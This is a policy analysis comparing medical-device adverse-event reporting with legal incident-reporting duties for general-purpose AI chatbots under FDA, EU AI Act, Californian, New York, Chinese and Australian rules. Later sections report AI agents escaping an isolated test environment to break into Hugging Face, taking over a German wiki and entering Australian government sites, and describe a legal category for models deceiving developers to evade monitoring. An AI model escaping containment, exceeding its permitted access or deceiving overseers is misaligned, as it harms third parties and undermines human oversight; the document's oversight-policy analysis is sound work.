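The FDA has authorised hundreds of medical devices that contain AI, and they are the closest test of how well vigilance works for software that learns from data. Most do one narrow task, such as marking suspicious areas on a scan, so a general-purpose chatbot would be harder to monitor.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 such devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers state that more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices. This is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product code, in which the top four codes account for 82%, but the reports are highly concentrated on either figure. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk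 Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that only 36 of 691 AI devices had any reports.

The other devices may be safe or little used. Their errors may also go unrecorded because doctors who disagree with the software overrule it. Babic and his co-authors imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that emergency doctors stop looking at it. Nobody would report this to the manufacturer because it wouldn't seem like a malfunction.

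Even among devices that have been the subject of reports, the number of reports is a poor guide to danger. Many of the 275 reports about the glucose monitor described mistakes by users, including a man who had used an expired test strip. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

Reports on AI devices also lack basic facts more often than other device reports. The event date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None gave the event's location, although 90% of all device reports also omit it. Location matters particularly for AI because software that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

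Investigating that possibility requires knowing whose data the developer used to train and test the product. MAUDE reports do not include this, and the FDA's public summaries of its decisions seldom do. Lin and colleagues found that the summaries for 95.5% of devices gave no demographic information about the people in the supporting studies.

Some AI failures also do not show up in any single case. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and he turns out not to have it. The estimate may still have been right, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. If the program gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but only someone who sees all the results can know that. Babic and colleagues point out that individual reports cannot capture this sort of error, or a gradual loss of accuracy as the patients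 change. They propose that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on performance and on changes to the training data or the conditions of use.

Some of the paper's other criticisms seem less fair. Both reports classified as deaths in its sample came from families who said the glucose monitor had nothing to do with the death, and a report of an injury after a heart scan turned out to involve an analyst's mistake, not a software fault. The paper treats these reports as misclassified and suggests independent investigation before companies file reports of serious harm. But the rules are designed to collect reports on suspicion, even of user error. Investigating first would make the records more accurate but delay them. It would be simpler for companies to correct the classification in a supplemental report after investigating.

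Even a careful reader often can't tell from a report whether the AI was at fault. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that 108, about a quarter, might involve the AI, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell.

An earlier analysis of 266 events suggests that investigators may be wrong to start with the algorithm. According to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% of the events involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithms. Problems with how people used the devices, and what they used them for, were more likely to harm patients. A vigilance system that accepted only reports of faulty algorithms would have missed most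 of these events.

The lack of a denominator is a problem here too. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Before that, in the device's first three years or so on the market, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. A rise after the change would be a good reason to investigate. Showing that the AI had made surgery more dangerous would also require knowing how many operations surgeons performed with each version, and whether news of the AI had made them more willing to report problems.

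### What the system does catch

In 2022 FDA staff reviewing adverse event reports about a silicone breathing tube saw that some tubes had failed to ventilate patients properly, which could be fatal. The agency wrote to health care providers. Two days later the manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice, and the FDA later put the recall in its most serious class. In July 2024, after 77 complaints in about four years, the company told customers to stop using the tubes and remove them. The response was slow, but reports from different hospitals had shown a pattern that one hospital might have put down to bad luck, and supporters of vigilance for AI hope for similar results.

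FDA inspections can make up for some missing reports. In 2023 an investigator visiting the maker of a warming blanket learned that some had overheated and burned patients. The company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. Because reporting was mandatory, the investigator had a clear violation to act on. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December.

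Adverse event reports also inform safety warnings. FDA's *Postmarket Device Safety-Related Communications*, a report to Congress, counts 51 safety notices and letters about devices in 2023 and 2024, 32 of which gave new safety information. It lists adverse event reports among the evidence behind them, along with inspections, laboratory tests, required studies and scientific papers. The agency does not say how many of the warnings depended on the reports, so it is hard to judge how much vigilance contributed.

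The FDA has also become faster at telling the public about likely high-risk recalls. It used to wait until it had classified a recall, which still took an average of 32 business days in 2024 for the most serious class. Under a pilot programme that began in November 2024, it issues early alerts for some types of device. In one case GAO describes, the FDA alerted the public three business days after the recall began.

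There is some evidence that AI devices with adverse event reports are more likely to have been recalled. Lin and colleagues found that companies had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39%) and 26 of the 655 without (4%). We would expect this if reports helped to reveal faulty products, but the comparison does not show which came first, and a recall can prompt people to report. Widely used devices may also have more reports and more recalls.

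In the same study, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no visible report. Ren and colleagues, who also searched safety notices from 18 European countries, found no report or notice for 22 of 43 recalled AI devices. Some companies may have found a fault through their own testing and fixed it before it hurt anyone. Others may have acted on complaints that never reached a public database, and the public record does not distinguish between the two.

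No one has measured how many injuries device vigilance prevents. Doing so would be difficult because every large market has some version of it, so there is no obvious comparison group. Its critics mostly want to add to it. An editorial published with the study by Everhart and colleagues argues that MAUDE can be useful alongside active surveillance of routine health records, and that such surveillance deserves much more support.

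Health records could show how many patients received a particular implant and how many later needed another operation, even if no doctor suspected the device. This would supply the $N$ and $h$ that MAUDE lacks. Records help much less when nobody has noted which device a patient used, or when the harm has no diagnostic code of its own. For example, a hospital might record the injury from an overheated blanket only as a burn. A nurse who knew where to send a report could explain how the injury happened.

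## Are general-purpose chatbots already medical devices in law?

General-purpose chatbots are usually not medical devices in law. American and European law define a medical device by the purpose its maker intends, and developers offer ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for almost any purpose. These chatbots do not become medical devices just because many people use them for health advice or emotional support. Their status is less clear once a developer advertises a chatbot for health or builds features for patients, and the FDA has not yet explained when that would make it a device.

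### The maker's purpose

In the United States, a product is a device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat, relieve, cure or prevent a disease. Products meant to affect the body's structure or functions can also count. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for the agency's outside advisers, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and this evidence matters more than what executives privately meant.

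Section 801.4 of the federal food and drug regulations also lets the FDA consider whether a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it has never advertised. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their medicines, so the FDA could argue that the company intends this use. That would be a bold argument, because search engine companies know the same about their own users, and a rule based on knowledge alone would make their products devices as well.

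The FDA's treatment of smartphones suggests that it would hesitate to regulate general-purpose chatbots as medical devices. According to FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, a phone maker doesn't become a device manufacturer just because its phone can run a medical app. Chatbot developers could claim the same treatment, but the comparison only partly works, because another company usually wrote the medical app and the FDA can hold that company responsible. When ChatGPT itself produces a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug, as Bowen Wan's parents allege it did, there is no other company to hold responsible.

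The EU's 2017 medical device Regulation ties the test more closely to the manufacturer's words. Software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Regulators look for that purpose in the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. The preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, as well as general-purpose software, even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

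Google could make Gemini a medical device by advertising it to doctors for checking drug interactions, but a doctor in Munich does not make it one by asking about an interaction. Under the current rules, Gemini would then normally be in class IIa, the second-lowest risk class, or higher, because it would supply information for treatment decisions. An independent notified body would have to certify it before sale.

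### What could turn a chatbot into a device

Whether software counts as a wellness product can depend on how the company words its claims, under FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), which the agency revised in January. The company may claim that its software helps people relax or manage stress, or even that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". If it claims that the software helps treat an anxiety disorder, the software no longer falls within the wellness category.

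The FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products are devices or to enforce device rules against them, including the duty to report adverse events under Part 803. A company can therefore avoid device vigilance in practice by making a wellness claim rather than a medical one for the same software.

Some chatbots might fail the "low risk" condition, but the FDA wrote it with physical hazards in mind. A product fails if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses a technology that could endanger people without specific controls, such as lasers, sunlamps or electrical stimulation of the nervous system. It is unclear whether the FDA would decide that a chatbot that talks to suicidal users also fails.

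A product's features can also take it out of the wellness category. In a passage mainly about products that estimate measures such as blood pressure, the FDA excludes any product whose interface or functions include treatment guidance meant to direct medical care. A schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug looks like treatment guidance. But even if ChatGPT lost the wellness exemption, it would be a device only if it met the definition in the Act, and the FDA would again have to ask what OpenAI intended.

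Congress separately excluded some software that advises health professionals. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software must, among other conditions, let professionals review the basis for its advice so that they need not rely mainly on the software. This exclusion does not cover software for patients.

Suppose a developer adds a chatbot feature that reads a user's prescriptions and proposes new doses. The feature might fall outside device law if the developer offered it only to neurologists and showed them the reasoning and sources behind each proposal. It would probably be a device if offered to patients, because the developer would struggle to deny that a tool for adjusting doses is intended for treatment. The rest of the chatbot need not become a device too, since the FDA's policy for products that combine device and non-device functions is to assess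 the device function.

Terms of use that tell people not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice would not stop the medication feature from making it a medical device. The terms are evidence of what the developer intends, but the feature is stronger evidence that the developer intends a medical use. The same disclaimer is more persuasive for a chatbot with no health features or health advertising, because it is consistent with everything else the company has said and done.

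If a start-up designs a treatment for depression that runs on an OpenAI model, the start-up is the device manufacturer. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, the FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished device. The agency has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could cite with permission. If a patient died, the start-up would have to report it, but OpenAI would not, even if only OpenAI's engineers could find out why the model had answered as it did.

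### Where the FDA stands

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to discuss generative AI in mental health. By then it had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none for mental health. The FDA told the committee that most mental health apps on the market were consumer wellness products, which the agency had not reviewed.

The committee considered an imaginary chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression. The FDA then changed the scenario. The company would first sell the chatbot without a prescription, then let it diagnose and treat people on its own, then offer it for several conditions to users who felt sad but had no diagnosis. Finally, the agency asked about children. The exercise did not settle whether ChatGPT is a device. A sad user with no diagnosis could easily be a ChatGPT user, but the imaginary company says that its product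 diagnoses and treats depression, and OpenAI does not say this of ChatGPT.

Two months before the meeting, the agency had asked for public comment on how to measure how well AI devices perform in actual use. That request also concerned products that were already devices, although some commenters wanted to discuss chatbots.

In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, one on wellness products and one on decision-support software. Martin Makary, then the commissioner, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentioned AI, and they found it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

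By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices but apparently none that used generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In March the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients. This status gives a product closer attention during review but does not permit its sale. Congress has told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release.

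The FDA's most recent major statement is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. It suggests rating software on two scales, the first for what the software does (from giving information to acting on its own) and the second for how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Software that gives a patient a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug would rate high on the second scale. It would also rate above plain information on the first, because it directs the patient to do something.

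However, the scales apply only to devices, and Covington notes that the FDA does not say which functions are devices. The agency acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI tools now spreading through healthcare may fall outside the focus of its oversight. It also lists unclear boundaries of intended use among these products' risks, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). The paper's most interesting question for vigilance is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

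None of this is binding. FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legislation. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it would inform future guidance. That guidance may be a long way off, because the key guidance that followed a similar 2019 paper on AI devices took years to appear, according to Covington.

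### Should function decide instead?

In December 2025, scholars from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon responded to an FDA request for comment, describing chatbots as being in a "legal gray zone" (Stanford HAI, 2025). They cite a representative survey of 2,000 American adults, 24% of whom had used a language model for mental health. Some of these people use ChatGPT or Claude, and others use apps built for therapy. There are also personas such as Character.ai's "Trauma Therapist", in which a general-purpose model is instructed to play a role. Personas show the weakness of the intended-purpose test particularly well, because the name leads users to expect therapy while the company can deny offering it.

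The scholars' recommendations would force companies to designate a separate "therapy" version of their chatbots, with a greater responsibility for safety. None of the six would make function alone decide what counts as a device, but a therapy version would give regulators a declared purpose to work with. People may not switch to it, however. A user who has confided in the ordinary version for three years has good reason to stay with it, and the scholars themselves expect people to keep finding ways to use language models for mental health whatever the safeguards. A therapy version would also have done little for Wan, whose questions were about the dose of an epilepsy drug.

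One argument for going further and classifying products by what they do is that a patient who follows a bad dosing schedule faces the same danger whether the company calls its product a medical device or a general assistant. Under the present test, the company writes the product's description, so it has a large say in which rules apply.

But a general-purpose chatbot's function changes with each conversation. On a pure function test, ChatGPT would have been a device when Wan asked about her medication but not when she asked about her relationships. This would make approval before sale very difficult, since nobody can run a clinical trial of every health question a user might ask. The changing function is much less of a problem for vigilance, which begins after something has gone wrong. By then there is a particular conversation to read, and a reader can usually tell whether it was about health.

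*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, a December 2025 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues against device status. It is mostly about wellness chatbots such as Ash and Wysa, but its arguments could extend to ChatGPT. The FDA used the November meeting to restate an existing policy, which covers only software that already meets the definition of a device, but the article treats the meeting as a threat to bring many wellness chatbots under device rules.

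The article's legal argument is that these chatbots offer coping skills and general support and do not claim to treat any condition. This is a largely accurate description of how the current test works, but it does little to show whether the test is a good one. It also fits awkwardly with the article's own evidence of benefit, which includes a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among users of a chatbot called Therabot. If a company advertised that figure, the FDA might well treat it as a claim to treat depression.

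The article also objects to the cost, which it gives as an annual registration fee of $11,423 plus the expense of evidence and paperwork before and after sale. The fee would be negligible for OpenAI or Google, though it might matter to a small start-up. The larger burden is probably the evidence required before sale, but a legislature could impose a duty to report harm without requiring any such evidence.

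The article's best argument is that chatbots are cheap and available all night, while millions of Americans cannot easily see a mental health professional. If device status led developers to block health questions, people without a doctor would lose the most. A chatbot that refused to discuss stopping a drug would also turn away someone who wanted to know whether stopping suddenly was dangerous. A reporting duty would be less likely to make developers block health questions, but it could if they came to see every health conversation as something they might have to report to a regulator.

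### Stretching device law or copying its duties

The FDA could try to stretch device law to cover general-purpose chatbots by treating their design and known uses as proof that developers intend them for medical purposes. The duties to report, investigate and correct would then apply without a new statute, and so would the rest of device law. Developers would have to register and follow quality-system rules. A moderate-risk device also normally needs FDA clearance before sale, although the agency can exempt some types.

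Developers would also have grounds to challenge the FDA in court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) already insists that "device" should not include tools outside the statutory definition. Even if the FDA won, device law would cover only health-related harms, so nobody would have to report a case in which a chatbot persuaded someone to hand their savings to a swindler.

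A legislature could instead copy the three duties into a separate law that applies to any chatbot with more than a certain number of users, whatever its maker says it is for. Developers could then no longer avoid the duties by rewording an advertisement. But in device law, intended purpose helps to define a malfunction as well as which products are covered, so legislators who dropped it would need another way to define when a chatbot has failed.

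A separate law still seems the better fit for general-purpose chatbots, because the FDA would have to stretch the definition of a device to cover them and then apply rules written for products with a fixed use. Device law could continue to govern features that developers build for patients, such as the medication tool imagined above. A death involving one of those features might fall under both laws, so legislators would have to decide whether one report could satisfy both.

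## What must AI developers report by law today?

Developers of the most capable AI models must report certain incidents to the authorities in the European Union, China and California. New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from the start of 2027. Legislators wrote the American laws mainly with catastrophes in mind. Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act would probably require a report after the death of a single chatbot user.

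Published counts of these laws disagree, partly because the laws are so new. Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025, before the American laws. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) listed only the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. It omits Illinois, and it also omits China, possibly because China's rules are about illegal content rather than injury.

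### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticized.

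The word "indirectly" is important for chatbots because it seems to extend the definition to harm that occurs only when someone acts on a chatbot's answer, such as by following a bad dosing schedule.

The AI Act's definition covers only incidents that led to serious harm, whereas the one in EU device law also includes incidents that might have. If ChatGPT drew up a dangerous schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug and the user's neurologist saw it in time, OpenAI would not have to report it, although the maker of a pump that made a comparable error would.

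Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act links this term to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are obvious candidates. The developer of a model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also report possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, inform national authorities.

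A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for the reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health or for the other kinds of harm in the Act. The 10-day deadline applies even if the developer only reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the death.

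The first report must give the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then the developer must have analysed the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. As in American device law, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

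The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also covers near misses, though developers don't have to report each one. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and decide whether their safety framework is still adequate. If a serious incident follows, the developer must also report any related pattern of near misses that its monitoring has found. OpenAI might therefore have to record the schedule that the neurologist caught, if the company ever heard about it.

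Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine for an intentional or negligent breach can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

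### High-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act is much closer to device vigilance than Article 55 is. It covers high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 73* sets deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days, the same as in the device Regulation. Both laws allow 10 days to report a death. For a serious injury like the slowed breathing of the patient in the pump example, a device maker would have 10 days and the provider of a high-risk AI system would have 15. The period can begin when either the provider or a deployer learns of the incident.

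The report goes to the regulator in the country where the incident happened. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause, it must tell the authorities. The device Regulation has nearly the same rule. The regulator has seven days to take appropriate measures.

These duties would rarely apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because they cover high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products or serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification. Gemini does not become high-risk when someone asks it about a drug. If a high-risk system is a medical device, Article 73 requires its maker to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The maker reports deaths and injuries under medical-device law.

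Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it probably has nothing to apply to yet. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission also missed its 2 August 2025 deadline for guidance on the article, and a draft from the European Commission (2025) appeared that September.

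Under the same amendment, the AI Office, rather than national regulators, supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model. If ChatGPT ever counted as high-risk, OpenAI would answer mainly to the AI Office, which already receives its Article 55 reports.

### The American states

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the few companies that train the largest models, to report "critical safety incidents". They normally have 15 days, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a 24-hour limit when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That limit applies only to critical safety incidents, so SB 53 does not otherwise require a developer to tell anyone when it sees a chatbot user in immediate danger.

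There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

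A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain types, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. They cut the time limit for reporting to 72 hours, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that both use California's definition. They also criticise all three laws for requiring little more in a report than the date and a brief summary. By contrast, an EU regulator would eventually receive a root-cause analysis.

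California has a separate law, SB 243, on companion chatbots, which it defines as those that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT might well be covered, since some people use it for companionship, although OpenAI could argue that it is a general tool. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report what happened to any of the users.

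### China, Australia and Washington

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem by means such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The measures therefore combine a duty to report with a duty to correct, but both depend on the content being illegal, and a chatbot can also hurt someone with legal text.

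| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | Providers of high-risk systems | Two to 15 days | National regulators, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Set by member states, except where the AI Office supervises |
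| **California SB 53** | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers |
| **New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027)** | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | State agencies | In New York, up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **California SB 243** | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly, from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | Users harmed by a violation can sue |
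| **China's 2023 measures** | Providers of generative AI services | Promptly | The relevant authorities | Warnings, suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws |

Australia plans to join this list. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into government websites, including one with Medicare statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review in November. One is to "consider" mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. Another is to explore measures, such as legal protection for those who report, to encourage prompt reporting, including of near misses. A third is to examine a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The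 government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, and the prime minister has promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

At the end of November 2026, no US federal law clearly required comparable reporting. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), describes a bill that would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

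Some general laws cover related problems. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people of certain leaks of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that misled consumers about safety. None of these laws requires a company to report that a chatbot may have injured someone.

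### A break-in by AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, apparently without being told to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

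Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out three of California's four categories and leaves only the one about deception. Arnold and Llerena find its first two elements arguable. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it is unclear whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The break-in also happened during a test, though not one designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The last element, that the event showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, is the hardest to satisfy.

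Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate before it can tell whether any of this is true, even though a report is meant to start that kind of investigation. Their objection seems right, and the "reasonably suggests" test in American medical-device law is an alternative.

Californian officials said that the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be at fault for an incident that it had no duty to report. But the state's reporting law did not cover an incident that the state considered serious enough for a lawsuit.

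OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, because it did not obviously cause any of the four harms in the Act. The Commission has said that serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the incident, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

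The Code of Practice makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it owed no report. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A voluntary code cannot widen the definition in the Act, but a company that relies on the Code to show compliance would have trouble explaining why it had ignored the reporting provision. The AI Office's investigation may settle whether OpenAI owed a report, or it may deal only with the quality of the report the office received.

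OpenAI has also reported an event that fits the definition even less well. Its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and the Commission confirmed in September that the company had filed a serious incident report about it. The Commission did not say when it received the report or under which article OpenAI filed it. Hennis suggests that the Code's assurance that reporting is not an admission made it easier to file in a doubtful case. OpenAI had also just said that it needed to disclose more, so reading the law narrowly would have looked bad. A company under less scrutiny might have decided that it did not have to report.

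### The death of one user

Suppose someone in Wan's position lives in Munich. Over several months she asks the current version of ChatGPT how to come off her epilepsy drug, follows the schedule it gives her, and dies. Her parents send OpenAI the conversations.

OpenAI would probably have to report the death under Article 55. The Act includes indirect causes, and the Code requires a first report of a death within 10 days on reasonable suspicion, so OpenAI would not have to accept that ChatGPT caused it. If she had survived a dangerous seizure, or had a severe mental breakdown after the conversations, the deadline would be 15 days.

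The argument for reporting seems stronger than the argument against it, mainly because the definition of a serious incident refers to "the death of a person" and sets no minimum number of victims. Under the Code, developers should also consider risks to public health, including public mental health. A court might disagree, though. OpenAI could object that Article 55 is about systemic risk, which the Act describes in terms of effects on the whole European market or on society. The risks that the Code singles out, such as biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, have little to do with one patient's medication.

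Whether the duty applies could depend on the version of ChatGPT. Wan mostly used GPT-4o, which was on the market well before August 2025. OpenAI therefore had until August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act, and withdrew it long before then. If Wan had lived in Munich, OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not yet apply to GPT-4o.

OpenAI would also have to find out about the death. Mengesha and colleagues note that, for general-purpose models, the duty to report falls on the developer and not on deployers. Article 55 doesn't require the woman's neurologist, or the hospital that received her body, to tell OpenAI anything, whereas an American hospital that suspected an infusion pump had contributed to a death would have to tell the pump's maker. If the Munich parents kept the conversations to themselves, there might never be a report.

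Article 73 would not require a report of the woman's death, even after its postponed rules take effect, because ChatGPT is not a high-risk system. But if she had used an app sold as a treatment for epilepsy, that app would be a medical device, and its maker would have to report her death under device law.

If she had lived in Sacramento, SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report. Nobody stole the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The nearest category is loss of control that causes death or injury, but OpenAI could change or withdraw ChatGPT at any time, so it would be a stretch to say that it had lost control. Even 60 such deaths in different households would probably not count as a catastrophe, because the law requires them to come from a single incident. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois in 2027, because they share the definition.

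SB 243 would not alert the state to the death either. If ChatGPT had recognised that the woman was thinking of suicide and given her a crisis line's number, OpenAI would add one referral to its yearly total. If she only wanted a lower dose, as Wan did, OpenAI might have nothing to add. Her parents could sue under SB 243 if OpenAI had broken the law's safety requirements and this had injured their daughter, but they would have to discover the violation themselves.

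In China, the provider's duty would depend on whether the chatbot's answers were illegal. Text urging someone to kill herself would be more likely to count as illegal than poor advice about a prescription. Australia's future law may or may not cover a death of this kind. The review's examples are misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, but the list is worded "including but not limited to", so the government could choose to cover such a death too.

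Even in Munich, where OpenAI would probably have to report, the parents might never learn whether it had done so. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU does not require these reports to be published or collected in one place. A researcher could search MAUDE for similar deaths involving a pump, but would have no equivalent database for ChatGPT.

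## What do AI developers report voluntarily, and how does that compare with device makers' record?

AI developers voluntarily publish a lot, but very little of it is about harm to users. Most of it describes how they test their models, how criminals misuse them and, since the summer of 2026, how AI agents have misbehaved during training and testing. Device makers often report late and leave out basic details, but the law requires them to report individual deaths and injuries.

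### What the companies publish

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Some also answer a standard set of questions under a voluntary scheme run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes its red-teaming, in which experts and automated programs attack a model before release to find its weaknesses. These documents resemble the evidence that a device maker gathers before sale, and they are more useful for learning which problems a company expected than which ones occurred.

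OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish reports on misuse, for example by fraudsters and state-backed hackers. OpenAI has also estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking in a given week.

AI developers' reports on particular incidents are closer to medical-device vigilance. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published a technical report and allowed METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Anthropic has published what Fischer and Presta call a comprehensive report on similar break-outs by its models.

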